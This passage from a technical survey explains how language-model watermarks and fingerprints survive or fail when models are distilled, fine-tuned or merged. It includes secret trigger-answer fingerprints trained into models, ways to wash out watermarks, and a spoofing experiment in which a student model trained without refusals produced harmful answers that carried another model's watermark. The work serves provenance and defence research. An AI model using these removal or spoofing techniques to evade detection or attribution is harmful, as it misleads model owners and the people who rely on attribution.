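With $\gamma=0.25$, $G$ is typically about 25%. Setting $\delta=1$ raises it to 48%, and $\delta=2$ to 71%. The bias has much less effect when the model is almost certain of the next token. If a token outside the green list has a probability of 99%, even $\delta=2$ raises $G$ only from 1% to 7%.

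To test a text, the keyholder recomputes the list at every position and counts the green tokens. An unmarked text of 200 tokens has about 50, give or take 6. The p-value is the probability that a text written without the key would have at least as many green tokens as the text being tested. For a count of 100 out of 200, it is below one in a trillion. Half of all unmarked texts should have a p-value above 0.5. The keyholder can run the test without the model or the prompt.

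A short window is easier to learn but has drawbacks. At $k=0$ the whole text uses one green list, and *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) points out that outsiders can work out such a list by studying the output. Short windows also make the text more repetitive.

### What the student has to store

With the key, this scheme is a rule that covers every possible window. For a student model without the key, it is much more like a memorised-key watermark. The lists for "old" and "ancient" are unrelated, so learning one doesn't help with the other. The prompts in a test may be new, but the student can favour the right tokens only after windows that appeared in its training data.

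Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, tested how far a student gets. (This is a Stanford group, not the IBM group behind the patent.) Their student trained on 640,000 samples of 256 tokens, or about 164 million tokens, with a vocabulary of 32,000. This is how thinly the training data spreads over the windows:

| Window | Possible windows | Tokens to classify as green or not, over all windows | Average appearances of each window |
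|---|---|---|---|
| $k=0$ | 1 | 32,000 | 164 million |
| $k=1$ | 32,000 | 1 billion | 5,120 |
| $k=2$ | 1 billion | 33 trillion | 0.16 |

If every pair of tokens had an independent list, storing all the lists for $k=2$ would take over three terabytes, more than 200 times the size of a model with 7 billion weights. But real text repeats common pairs such as "of the" many thousands of times, while most of the billion possible pairs never occur. A student can learn the lists for common pairs, and since it will also write those pairs often, part of the watermark should show up in its text.

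### What the students learned

Gu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, as both teacher and student, with the green-list program attached to the teacher. In one version of the experiment, the student learned to match the teacher's adjusted probabilities by minimising

$$\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_w(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, $p_\theta$ holds the student's probabilities, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far they are from the teacher's. In the other version, the student saw only text that the teacher had written, as a copier would. The training texts or prompts came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For the test, each student continued 5,000 openings of news articles by 200 tokens, with no program attached. These are the median p-values for $\gamma=0.25$:

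| Setting | Teacher with the program | Student, from probabilities | Student, from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k=0$, $\delta=2$ | $6\times10^{-16}$ | $2\times10^{-17}$ | $2\times10^{-15}$ |
| $k=1$, $\delta=2$ | $4\times10^{-18}$ | $7\times10^{-9}$ | $8\times10^{-7}$ |
| $k=2$, $\delta=2$ | $9\times10^{-18}$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $k=0$, $\delta=1$ | $5\times10^{-4}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
| $k=1$, $\delta=1$ | $10^{-5}$ | 0.007 | 0.02 |

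The window length did not affect the teacher, which had the key, but it greatly affected the students. With one list, the students matched the teacher. With a list for each token, they lost much of the signal but kept enough to identify most texts. With pairs of tokens, half of the students' texts had a p-value of 0.1 or more, and one in ten unmarked texts would have a p-value of 0.1 or less.

A detail of the hash function suggests that the students stored each window separately. For $k=2$, Gu and colleagues added the ID numbers of the two tokens and hashed the sum. Only 63,999 sums are possible, so the billion possible pairs shared at most that many lists, and each list appeared about 2,560 times on average, half as often as for $k=1$. If the student had discovered the addition, $k=2$ should have been only somewhat harder than $k=1$, but the results were far worse. To discover it, the student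 would first have had to work out an arbitrary number for each of 32,000 tokens, and ordinary training gives little help with that.

The number of windows predicts how the results rank better than it predicts how large they are. Gu and colleagues also distilled a scheme by Scott Aaronson in which the hash gives every token a score between 0 and 1 and the program picks a token that is both likely and high-scoring. It leaves a far stronger trace than green lists, with a median p-value of about $10^{-75}$ in the teacher's text at $k=2$. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities produced text with a p-value of $2\times10^{-12}$ at $k=2$, but 0.1 at $k=3$ and 0.4 at $k=4$. Students can therefore learn a strong enough watermark at a window length where green lists mostly fail. Repetition may also have made the $k=2$ result look stronger, since that student's text was more repetitive than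 an unmarked model's.

Training for five times as many steps on more data lowered the median p-value for green lists at $k=2$ from 0.1 to 0.012. In another test, Gu and colleagues varied the training between 5 million and 164 million tokens for $k=1$, and the watermark was still getting stronger at the upper end. They conclude that the harder watermarks can be learned but need more data. The size of the student seems to matter less. Pythia 1.4B, a much smaller model with a different vocabulary, learned from the Llama model's text and had median p-values of $2\times10^{-17}$, $4\times10^{-6}$ and 0.1 for $k=0$, 1 and 2, close to the larger student's.

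### From web pages to scientific papers

The news prompts were new to the students but not very different from web pages. Gu and colleagues repeated the test with openings from Wikipedia articles and scientific papers. The table gives median p-values at $\delta=2$ for students that learned from probabilities.

| | News | Wikipedia | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k=0$, teacher | $6\times10^{-16}$ | $5\times10^{-17}$ | $6\times10^{-33}$ |
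| $k=0$, student | $2\times10^{-17}$ | $3\times10^{-19}$ | $2\times10^{-31}$ |
| $k=1$, teacher | $4\times10^{-18}$ | $2\times10^{-17}$ | $5\times10^{-25}$ |
| $k=1$, student | $7\times10^{-9}$ | $10^{-7}$ | $3\times10^{-7}$ |
| $k=2$, student | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Gu and colleagues describe the watermark as relatively robust to a change of domain, which is fair, since a p-value of $3\times10^{-7}$ is still strong evidence. But the table also shows a difference between the two kinds of learning. On scientific papers, the teacher's watermark became much stronger, probably because the next token is less predictable there and the bias has more effect. The $k=0$ student's watermark followed its teacher's almost exactly. The $k=1$ student's watermark weakened even though its teacher's strengthened, probably because scientific papers contain more windows that were rare on web pages, and the student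 had not learned their lists well. A token watermark can thus pass a test on unseen prompts largely because common words such as "of" and "the" appear in every domain.

### Contexts that share a list

The hash makes long windows hard to learn because it gives similar contexts unrelated token lists. Two later designs replace it with a rule that favours similar tokens in similar contexts.

Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, found distilled green lists with a longer window even harder to learn than Gu and colleagues had. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, so that 0.5 means guessing. A distilled watermark with a two-token window reached only 0.54, against 0.80 for Gu and colleagues. Their own method, OpenMark, uses a small neural network $M$. It reads a numerical summary $E$ of the last ten words and gives every token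 in the vocabulary a score between −1 and 1. The owner trains the language model to favour the high-scoring tokens and, at the same time, trains $M$ to choose scores that the language model can learn. Left alone, $M$ would make this easy by giving every token a score of zero, so the training penalises scores that are close to zero or that always favour the same tokens. To test a text of $N$ tokens, the owner averages the scores of the tokens in it:

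$$z=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}M\big(E(x_{i-10:i-1})\big)^{(x_i)}$$

On Llama 3 8B, this method detected 92% of marked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, while distilled green lists reached 83%. A model could not learn a hash of a ten-word window, because hardly any ten-word sequence appears twice, but with a smooth rule, what it learns about one context carries over to similar ones. Xue and colleagues stress the joint training, but when they used a neural rule fixed in advance, the detection rate only fell to 86%. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from having a learnable rule.

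Xue and colleagues used OpenMark to watermark three models separately, then ran each detector on the output of all three. The detectors flagged 91% to 92% of the texts from their own model and 0.4% to 1.3% of the texts from the others, close to the intended false positive rate of 1%.

In OpenStamp, Bakshi and colleagues avoid distillation altogether. The last layer of a language model multiplies its internal state $h$ by a matrix to get a score for each token. They add to that matrix a fixed offset

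$$\Delta W=G\,S\,P$$

in which $P$ moves $h$ into a space where contexts with similar meanings lie close together, $S$ uses that position to choose among a limited number of green lists, and $G$ contains the lists. The owner trains $P$ and $S$ separately, so the language model itself has nothing to learn. On Llama 2 7B, the owner could detect over 99% of texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. After another model had paraphrased the texts, detection was still 91%, compared with 60% for distilled green lists.

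OpenStamp detects its watermark by comparing how likely the text is under the marked and the original weights. The owner therefore has to keep the original weights secret, so the method can't be used for a model that is already public. Bakshi and colleagues also warn that the score of unmarked text depends on who wrote it, so there is no universal p-value.

A third approach does not use green lists. GaussMark, by Block and colleagues, adds random noise to some of the model's weights and later tests whether a text fits that noise. *MarkTune* (2025) trains the model further on its own output, with a reward for a strong GaussMark signal and a penalty for losing quality. It reports that the watermark also generalises to unseen data.

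### Ordinary text wears the watermark away

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned their $k=1$ student on ordinary web text for up to 2,500 steps and found that this removed the watermark, even though the training was not designed as an attack and did not use the key.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) reported the first systematic test of such watermarks, using Llama 2 7B and several published methods. Neither quantisation to 4 bits nor pruning half the weights had much effect on distilled green lists at $k=1$, which makes sense because both procedures are meant to leave the model's output unchanged. Merging and fine-tuning did much more damage. The table combines these results with later ones. It shows detection rates at differing false-positive rates, so the rows are not a ranking.

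| Watermark | Change to the model | Before | After | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled green lists, Llama 2 7B (Gloaguen and colleagues) | Equal merge with the unmarked original | 99% | 50% | 5% |
| The same | 500 steps on web text, all weights | 99% | 35% | 5% |
| The same | 500 steps on web text, adapter only | 99% | 76% | 5% |
| Distilled green lists, Llama 3 8B (Xue and colleagues) | 1,500 steps on mathematics | 83% | 8% | 1% |
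| OpenMark, Llama 3 8B (Xue and colleagues) | 1,500 steps on mathematics | 92% | 17% | 1% |

To find out why fine-tuning does this, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a marked model on ordinary text, on watermarked text, and on text written with the preferences reversed. Watermarked text preserved the signal, ordinary text destroyed it, and reversed text also caused a steep fall. Each training step raises the probability of the token that actually comes next, and in ordinary text that token is usually off the green list. The model probably unlearns the lists for common windows first, because those windows appear most often in the new text, and those are the lists it had learned best. OpenMark's training therefore penalises the model if a small step towards reversed text would make it much better at producing such text. As the table shows, this slowed the loss of the watermark but didn't prevent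 it.

In the newest test of OpenStamp, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026, *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*) generated 64-token texts and counted a text as marked if it was at least 100 times as likely under the marked weights as under the original ones. Quantisation to 8 bits and pruning of 30% of the weights changed the detection rate by no more than about four percentage points. After 500 steps of adapter training on web text, the rate fell from 94.8% to 28.8% on Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 11.6% on Mistral 7B. The training did not change the output layer, which holds the watermark, but it altered the rest of the network enough to shift the model's choices away from the favoured tokens.

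Marked texts still scored higher than unmarked ones 97.5% of the time on Llama and 93% on Mistral, but most no longer reached the strict threshold. The missed texts matter less to an owner trying to identify a model than to someone judging a single text. If 28.8% of a suspect model's texts pass, about fourteen in a sample of fifty would pass. None of the 500 texts from the unmarked Llama model passed. The owner would still need the pass rate for independent models, since Shekhar and colleagues tested only the original one.

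Fine-tuning weakens a learned watermark most on prompts like those in the fine-tuning data. Bakshi and colleagues trained watermarked versions of Llama 2 7B to follow instructions, then tested detection at a false-positive rate of 1%. On news openings, the detection rate was 95% for distilled green lists and 100% for OpenStamp. On instructions, it was 9% for distilled green lists and 70% for OpenStamp. An owner who tested only news prompts would have thought the green-list watermark was almost intact, although most people who use a chat service type instructions.

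Researchers at ETH Zurich have tried two ways of training the watermark in more firmly. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled green lists into GPT-2, a small older model, using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps on web text, detection at a 1% false-positive rate was 63%, compared with 47% for the usual amount. On mathematics it was 81%, compared with 48%. Using more than 200 times the training data improved detection, but only to a limited extent, and would be expensive for a large model.

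Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, imitate the damage during training. At each step, they mix the student's weights $\theta$ with the unmarked original's $\theta_0$,

$$\theta_M=\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0$$

with a random $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1, and train the student so that the mixture reproduces the watermark. With one common way of merging, detection was 25 points higher on average than with standard distillation, and up to 51 points higher. When they merged a version fine-tuned on German with one fine-tuned on mathematics, the result carried a stronger watermark than either parent. Fine-tuning alone remains a problem. In the subject of the fine-tuning, detection fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25%.

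Since the Stanford experiment, watermarks have come to tolerate compression well and merging better than before, and they can now use long windows. Fine-tuning is still their main weakness. When Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 2 7B on web text for 2,500 steps, none of the methods they tested kept a detection rate above 29%, even with 5% false positives allowed.

### Somebody else's model can learn it too

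A student model can learn the watermark from text alone, without the key, so people other than the owner can train it into their own models. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this using Llama 2-Chat 7B, watermarked with green lists at $k=1$, as the victim. They collected 52,000 of its answers to harmless instructions, dropped the refusals, and fine-tuned Alpaca 7B on the rest for about 1,200 steps. They then asked both models 200 toxic questions. The victim gave no harmful answers, while the fine-tuned Alpaca gave harmful answers to 71% of the questions. These harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002 under the victim's key, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate would attribute more than half of them to the victim.

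Gu and colleagues conclude that people should use watermarks to recognise machine-written text, not to blame a particular model for it. Gloaguen and colleagues think the danger matters less for models with public weights, because anybody can run such a model and get harmful text from it directly. A watermark in a suspect model's text doesn't establish how it got there, which makes ownership hard to prove. The model's builder may have copied the owner's weights, or trained on the owner's output, and an owner can use the watermark to detect such unauthorised distillation. The builder may also have trained on watermarked text from the web without knowing it.

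An owner can make imitation harder by using several keys. When Gu and colleagues marked half of the training text with one key and half with another, a student trained on it learned both watermarks, but only weakly. The median p-values were 0.01 and 0.03, compared with $8\times10^{-7}$ for a single key. The owner would then have to test every key and correct for the greater chance of a false match. Several keys would also weaken the trace that the owner would want to find in a model distilled without permission.

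## Detecting a distilled language model on new prompts

Gu and colleagues trained their student models only on watermarked text. A real copier would probably mix one company's answers with other data, and the trace in the resulting student may be too faint to detect in any single reply. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, worked out how an owner can still find it. They call a watermark radioactive if a model trained on the marked text carries a detectable trace, a term borrowed from earlier work on images. The watermark can be an ordinary green-list one that the owner uses to make machine-written text recognisable.

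### New prompts, familiar windows

Sander and colleagues argue that a student can show the trace only at context windows that occurred in its watermarked training text, because the hash gives different windows unrelated green lists. At any other window, the student's token choices match the green list no more often than an independent model's would.

The trigger input is therefore the window, and the prompt matters only because it affects which windows appear in the reply. A reply on a new topic shows the trace wherever it contains windows that appeared in the watermarked training text. A training set of 14 million tokens can contain at most 1.4% of the roughly one billion possible two-token windows. If only a twentieth of the set is watermarked, that part can contain at most 0.07%. Because some token pairs are very common, replies contain windows from the watermarked text far more often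 than these percentages suggest.

Sander and colleagues trained student models entirely on watermarked continuations of English Wikipedia articles, then tested 30,000 tokens of the students' output for the watermark. As in the experiments by Gu and colleagues, longer windows made the watermark harder to detect in the students' output. With green lists, the average p-value was about $10^{-44}$ for a one-token window, $10^{-10}$ for two tokens and 0.04 for four, although the watermark in the training text was about equally easy to detect at all three lengths.

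The choice of prompts matters for the same reason. Prompts from English Wikipedia gave a p-value below $10^{-50}$, while prompts in four other languages, which share few windows with English, gave values from $10^{-7.8}$ to $10^{-2.1}$. An owner who doesn't know what the copier collected can test several languages or subjects and combine the p-values by Fisher's method, which sums their logarithms and compares the total with what chance would produce. The combined p-value here was still below $10^{-50}$. Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, similarly assume that the traits students inherit from unwatermarked teachers are weaker and less stable on tasks unrelated to the distillation.

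The argument depends on the hash, because a smooth rule like OpenMark's, which treats similar contexts alike, could in principle leave a trace on windows that were not in the student's training data.

### What the owner can see

The test depends on how much access the owner has to the suspect model. If the model is open, for example because the copier has published its weights, the owner can feed in any text and read the probability of every possible next token. If the model is closed, the owner sees only its replies.

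Detection also depends on the owner's records. If the copier used an identifiable account, the owner may have kept everything that account received, including the training text. If the copier used many accounts to hide, the owner can't tell its queries from other users'. Sander and colleagues consider this second case the most realistic. The owner then generates new watermarked text of the kind the copier probably wanted, such as English instructions with answers. The student was not trained on this text, but its training data probably contained many of the same windows.

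The owner can test an open model in "reading mode", passing watermarked text through the student and noting which token the student would choose next at every position. Suppose the text so far ends in "the old" and the student's choice is "bridge". The owner checks whether "bridge" is on the green list for "the old", then moves on to the next word of the original text, whatever the student chose. The student is therefore tested only on windows that the owner's model produces.

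A closed model can be tested only on text it generates, which often contains windows that the owner's model seldom used. Tokens after those windows are green at the chance rate, so they add noise. The owner therefore lists the windows in the recorded text, or in a fresh batch of watermarked text if there are no records, and scores only the tokens that follow a listed window. When 1% of the training data was watermarked and the owner knew which 1%, scoring 75,000 tokens gave a p-value of about $10^{-12}$ with this filter and $10^{-8}$ without it. Without records, and with 10% of the data watermarked, the filter improved the average p-value only from $10^{-4.7}$ to $10^{-5.2}$.

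### Counting each window once

When the owner scores hundreds of thousands of tokens, a small statistical mistake can lead to a false accusation. The hash always gives the same list for the same window, so if the student model generates "of the city" 500 times, the owner has only one piece of evidence. The owner should therefore score each combination of window and next token only once.

The owner's marked text causes a less obvious error. Suppose it contains the sentence "The weather is nice" twice, and "nice" is green after "weather is". When a student processes the second sentence, it will predict "nice" by copying from the first, even if it never trained on the owner's text. Sander and colleagues therefore skip any window that has already appeared in the student's input. For a closed model, they skip windows that appear in the prompt.

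They checked both rules on a student trained without any watermarked text, for which the p-value should average 0.5. The averages were 0.46 with open access and 0.42 with closed access. Without the rule about windows the student had just read, the averages fell to 0.053 with open access and below $10^{-30}$ with closed access, so the closed-access test would have accused an innocent developer with near certainty.

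All of these tests used one unmarked student and varied the keys and texts. Relying on a single student matters less here than it would for an image trigger, because the randomness is in the owner's key. Any model built without contact with the watermark should choose green tokens at the rate $\gamma$, so the owner knows the background rate in advance. Some other schemes lack this guarantee. An earlier method replaces words with chosen synonyms and assumes that ordinary text uses each synonym at a fixed rate. When Sander and colleagues ran its code on unwatermarked answers, the p-value fell from 0.76 for 10 lines to about $10^{-12}$ for 1,000.

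### A student with 5% watermarked data

For the main experiment, Sander and colleagues had Llama 2-Chat 7B write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, watermarked with green lists at $k=2$, $\gamma=0.25$ and $\delta=3$. They also generated the same amount of unwatermarked text and mixed the two in different proportions, keeping the total constant. They then fine-tuned a Llama 1 7B student on each mixture for three passes. The student's average benchmark score was nearly the same whether none or all of the data was watermarked, so a copier would have had little reason to suspect a watermark.

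| | Owner has the training text | Owner has only similar new text |
|---|---|---|
| Open model | Below $10^{-30}$ with 1% watermarked data | Below $10^{-5}$ with 5% |
| Closed model | Below $10^{-10}$ with 1% | About $10^{-5}$ with 10% |

The test of a closed model without records took about 10,000 queries. The student wrote 1.5 million tokens, of which 600,000 remained after filtering and removing repeats. Having the training text helps when testing a closed model, because a student tends to repeat its old answers when given its old training questions.

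Owners may also have records that mix the copier's text with a lot of other traffic. Sander and colleagues simulated this for an open model with 5% watermarked training data by mixing the text the student was trained on with new text from the same teacher.

| Share of the owner's records that the student trained on | Average $\log_{10}p$ |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | −5.8 ± 1.8 |
| 1% | −6.5 ± 0.9 |
| 5% | −16.0 ± 2.6 |
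| 10% | Below −30 |

In the top row, 999 of every 1,000 passages were new to the student. The result is nearly the same as for entirely new text, so it must come mostly from windows that appear in both old and new passages. The much stronger results further down probably reflect passages that the student had seen in full. The ranges come from running the test on ten batches of text and don't include variation between separately trained students.

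Even where the p-value is convincing, the watermark signal is weak. The open-model test scored 225,000 tokens, and a p-value of $10^{-5.8}$ at that length means that about 25.4% of the student's tokens were green, instead of the 25% expected by chance. That is less than one extra green token in a 200-token reply, so an owner who ran the ordinary detector on a few replies would find nothing.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how the copier trains the student. In a test with fully watermarked data and only 10,000 scored tokens, $\log_{10}p$ was about −21 after one pass over the data and −35 after four. Training a compact adapter on a compressed model instead of all the weights weakened the evidence, raising $\log_{10}p$ from −32 to −11. When 10% of the original data carried the watermark, a second round of fine-tuning on text written by people, a simple way to clean up a student,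 raised it from −15 to −8. That is a large loss, but the remaining trace would still be strong evidence.

Without a watermark, an owner can test whether the student assigns higher probability to particular passages than to similar new ones. Sander and colleagues found that this membership test works only if the student model is open and the copier used more than about 2% of the passages in the owner's records. On new text, the test did no better than chance, because it can only detect memorisation of particular passages.

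### Choosing tokens that a student will learn

A green-list watermark gives every green token the same bonus, even one that makes no sense in the sentence. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) instead favours the green tokens that a student model is most likely to learn. Despite the name, the method is a token watermark rather than a question with a fixed answer.

The owner uses a small proxy model to stand in for the copier's unknown student. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the proxy gives to token $t$, $S$ the green list at this point in the text, and $L$ the proxy's total probability for green tokens. The owner wants to write the token that would raise $L$ the most if the proxy trained on it. For a small training step, the increase is proportional to the overlap between two gradients,

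$$\big\langle\nabla_\theta\log q_t,\;\nabla_\theta L\big\rangle$$

where $\theta$ stands for the proxy's weights. Each gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights, one to make $t$ more likely and the other to make green tokens more likely. Computing this for the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that training can change the score of any token about equally easily, and without affecting the others. The expression then reduces, apart from constants, to

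$$\Delta_t=q_t\,\big(\mathbb{1}[t\in S]-L\big),\qquad L=\sum_{i\in S}q_i$$

where $\mathbb{1}[t\in S]$ is 1 for green tokens and 0 for the rest. The owner adds $\lambda\Delta_t$ to the teacher's score for each token, with $\lambda$ setting the strength.

If green tokens have a total probability of 0.3, a green token to which the proxy assigns probability $q=0.2$ scores $0.2\times0.7=0.14$. An implausible green token with $q=0.0001$ scores only $0.0001\times0.7=0.00007$. A plausible token that is not green, with $q=0.4$, scores $-0.4\times0.3=-0.12$. The ordinary program would give both green tokens the same bonus.

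To test a suspect model, the owner collects $n$ pieces of text that all end in different windows and finds $g$, the average probability that the suspect gives to green tokens. For a closed model, $g$ is the share of green tokens among single sampled continuations. Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the number of abstract pictures needed for a demonstration, then yields

$$p=\exp\big(-2n(g-\gamma)^2\big)$$

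With $n=10{,}000$, $\gamma=0.25$ and $g=0.27$, the exponent is $-2\times10{,}000\times0.0004=-8$ and the p-value is about $3\times10^{-4}$. With 1,000 windows, the same excess of $g$ over $\gamma$ gives a p-value of 0.45, which is no evidence. The formula overestimates the p-value. For a closed model, an exact calculation for 2,700 green tokens out of 10,000 gives a few in a million.

Xu and colleagues tested the method with a two-token window and $\gamma=0.5$. In the main comparison, a 7-billion-weight reasoning model (the teacher) answered questions from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, and smaller students trained on its solutions. The researchers set both watermarks to a strength that left the teacher solving about two thirds of the problems, then trained 100 students with each watermark and 100 on unmarked solutions. In the hardest case, with a closed student from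 a different model family than the proxy, the new method detected 55% of marked students at a threshold that no unmarked student crossed, compared with 24% for ordinary green lists. Separately trained unmarked students are a better check on false alarms than varying the key on one student, but 100 of them are too few to establish a rate much below 1%.

Xu and colleagues produced the test text by having the teacher solve the training problems again with a different random seed, so the students had seen the prompts but not this wording. Two solutions to the same problem share names, quantities and stock phrases, and therefore many windows, so the 55% rate would probably be lower on new problems. Both watermarks were much easier to detect on the exact solutions the students had trained on, and there the new method had no clear advantage when the student differed from the proxy. Targeting seems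 to help mostly with the signal that carries over to new text, perhaps because tokens that are likely in one solution are likely to recur in another.

An owner might mark only the answers to accounts that look suspicious, so the researchers also tested mixtures of marked and unmarked solutions. Both watermarks weakened as the share of marked solutions fell, and neither was much use when that share was small.

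### A score from the student's own lessons

A much smaller p-value comes from *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer watermark from Meta. The watermark builds on Aaronson's scheme and switches at random between two keys, so that the same prompt doesn't always produce the same reply. In the distillation test, a 14-billion-weight teacher wrote solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems, using a three-token watermark window. After the researchers removed wrong and repetitive solutions, 2,352 remained. Training on these raised a 3-billion-weight student's score on GSM8K from 64.5% to 79.9%.

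They then ran reading mode on the same solutions the student had trained on, scoring 1.4 to 2.2 million distinct tokens for each watermark they compared. The p-value was $3.7\times10^{-110}$ when positions with many plausible next tokens got extra weight, and $2.1\times10^{-84}$ without the extra weight.

This is extremely strong evidence that the student learned from those solutions, but it isn't a held-out test. It is comparable to the earlier experiment's open-model results on known training text, where the p-value was below $10^{-30}$ even with 1% watermarked data. An owner could repeat the test only with the copier's exact training text and full access to the student. The trace would probably be much weaker on new problems, since the four-token windows in the earlier experiment left almost none.

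### Teaching the student to ask back

A teacher can also mark its answers with a pattern that doesn't depend on windows. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher, Llama 3.3 70B, hidden instructions to end its answers with a follow-up question about the user's aims or circumstances. Students were trained on the answers but not the instructions. Because the target response is a type of ending and any prompt can serve as a trigger input, a student can apply the rule to prompts on any subject.

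They trained 63 student models from three model families on answers to 3,009 prompts, then tested each student on 561 held-out prompts from a separate pool, after removing duplicates of the training prompts. Another language model judged whether each reply asked a question back, and its judgements agreed well with those of human judges. The teacher asked a question back in nearly every answer in one version, and in only about a fifth of its answers in another.

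| Model | Trained without the habit | Habit in nearly every answer | Habit in about a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.2% | 90.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.0% | 80.9% | 15.5% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.7% | 73.6% | 32.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 1.7% | 41.1% | 16.0% |

With the full habit, the students reached 88.9%, 80.9% and 45.2% of the teacher's rate on prompts they had never seen. With the weaker habit, the teacher asked a question back on a fixed subset of prompts that had nothing in common, so the students could not learn when to ask. Two of them asked at close to the teacher's overall rate. OLMo asked well above that rate, and it is unclear why.

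Students also picked up a subtler pattern. When the teacher included a phrase such as "If you're aiming for" in a fifth of its answers, the students used this kind of advice in 7% to 12% of replies, four to eight times as often as students trained without it. In a small study, 20 people rated conversations with and without the marks almost identically.

Yang and colleagues also tested paraphrasing by rewording users' prompts before the teacher answered them. This cut how often the teacher asked a question back from 90.9% to 60.4%. Students trained on those answers asked one back on about 48% of the held-out prompts for Gemma, 55% for OLMo and 18% for Qwen. The results varied a lot between runs, from 34% to 58% for Gemma. A copier is more likely to reword the teacher's answers than the prompts, but the researchers left that attack to later work. A copier could also delete a question at the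 end of an answer without using a paraphraser.

The background rate is a bigger problem for an ownership claim. Unlike a green list, the habit has no secret key, and plenty of chatbots end their replies with a question. The researchers deliberately used students with no earlier training as assistants, because such training might already have taught them a similar habit. The low rates in the table's first column therefore come from models that were unusually unlikely to ask questions. An independent chatbot that asked a question back in a sixth of its replies would look just like the Gemma student with the weaker habit, so an owner would have to measure the rate in many commercial assistants before making a claim.

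### An equation hidden in the reasoning

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) avoids a high background rate by using an association that no other model would have. The teacher model writes out its reasoning before each answer, and a second language model rewrites this reasoning without changing the logic or the result. In 10% of cases, the second model also inserts a secret equation, "x137 = 666". The owner later gives the suspect model the start of the equation and checks whether it answers "666".

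The table shows how often this method detected student models trained on GSM8K solutions. False alarms are detections of models that had not learned from the marked solutions.

| Student | Detected with 5 queries | Detected with 20 queries | False alarms with 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% |

Ordinary green lists, tested on the same students, failed to detect either Llama model, even with 20 queries. The synonym method gave false positives in 76% to 80% of trials with five queries, consistent with the faulty p-values that Sander and colleagues had found.

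The teacher's accuracy also rose with rewriting, from 88.8% to 91.0%. The watermarks that Xu and colleagues compared lowered the same teacher's accuracy to about 67%, though their shorter limit on answer length may explain part of the difference.

Ma and colleagues had another program paraphrase the teacher's solutions before the student trained on them. The watermark became stronger, which they attribute to the paraphrases reinforcing the association. It also survived the removal of three tokens on each side of every equals sign. Both treatments made the students worse at mathematics. However, the copier in these tests didn't know what to look for. An odd equation that appears in a tenth of the solutions to unrelated problems should be easy to find by counting repeated strings, and the copier could then delete it without changing the rest of the reasoning.

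The student has learned a single fact, although the researchers describe the watermark as a behaviour. It can produce that fact outside the mathematics problems where it learned it. But it can't work out from "x137 = 666" what "x138" should equal, so the owner can't make a new query from the fact, just as with a memorised key.

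## Question-and-answer fingerprints in language models

In the trace-rewriting experiment, student models learned "x137 = 666" from a teacher's answers. An owner can also train a fact like that directly into a model before releasing it. The owner chooses a secret question and an answer that no other model is likely to give, then fine-tunes the model until it gives that answer. If a suspect model gives the same answer, it probably comes from the owner's model. Researchers call this question and answer a fingerprint.

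Teaching a language model the answers to the secret questions is easy, because it memorises readily. Keeping its other behaviour unchanged is harder, so most owners mix in ordinary questions and train the model to answer those as before.

Fingerprints differ mainly in how they should generalise to unseen inputs. An owner who uses fixed questions wants the model to give the secret answer even when the text around a question changes, but never in response to a different question. With a family of questions, the owner wants the model to give the fingerprint response to every question that follows a secret rule, including questions written after training.

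### Ten private questions

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, describe a scheme with fixed questions. The owner writes ten questions, which may be strings of random tokens or natural questions that people seldom ask, and a list of 256 short answers such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". A hash function then assigns an answer to each question:

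$$a_i=R\big[\,H(q_i\,\|\,Q\,\|\,R)\bmod 256\,\big]$$

Here $q_i$ is one question, $Q$ is the set of ten, $R$ is the list of answers, and $\|$ joins texts end to end. The number in square brackets is a position in the list. Changing one word in any question changes the answers to all ten. A question gives no clue to its answer, so the model has to memorise the pairs, as an image classifier memorises abstract pictures with random labels.

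A company that runs a stolen model usually adds a system prompt, standing instructions that come before every conversation and can change the style of every reply. Russinovich and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write many system prompts, and trained the model to give the secret answer under all of them. They also put two to five random tokens before and after the question. The secret answer might spread to related questions, as it spread from one RFC citation to others in Lelle's experiment, so they also trained the model to give its ordinary replies to similar questions. If a secret question is about Jupiter's atmosphere, for example, a similar one might ask about Jupiter's weather.

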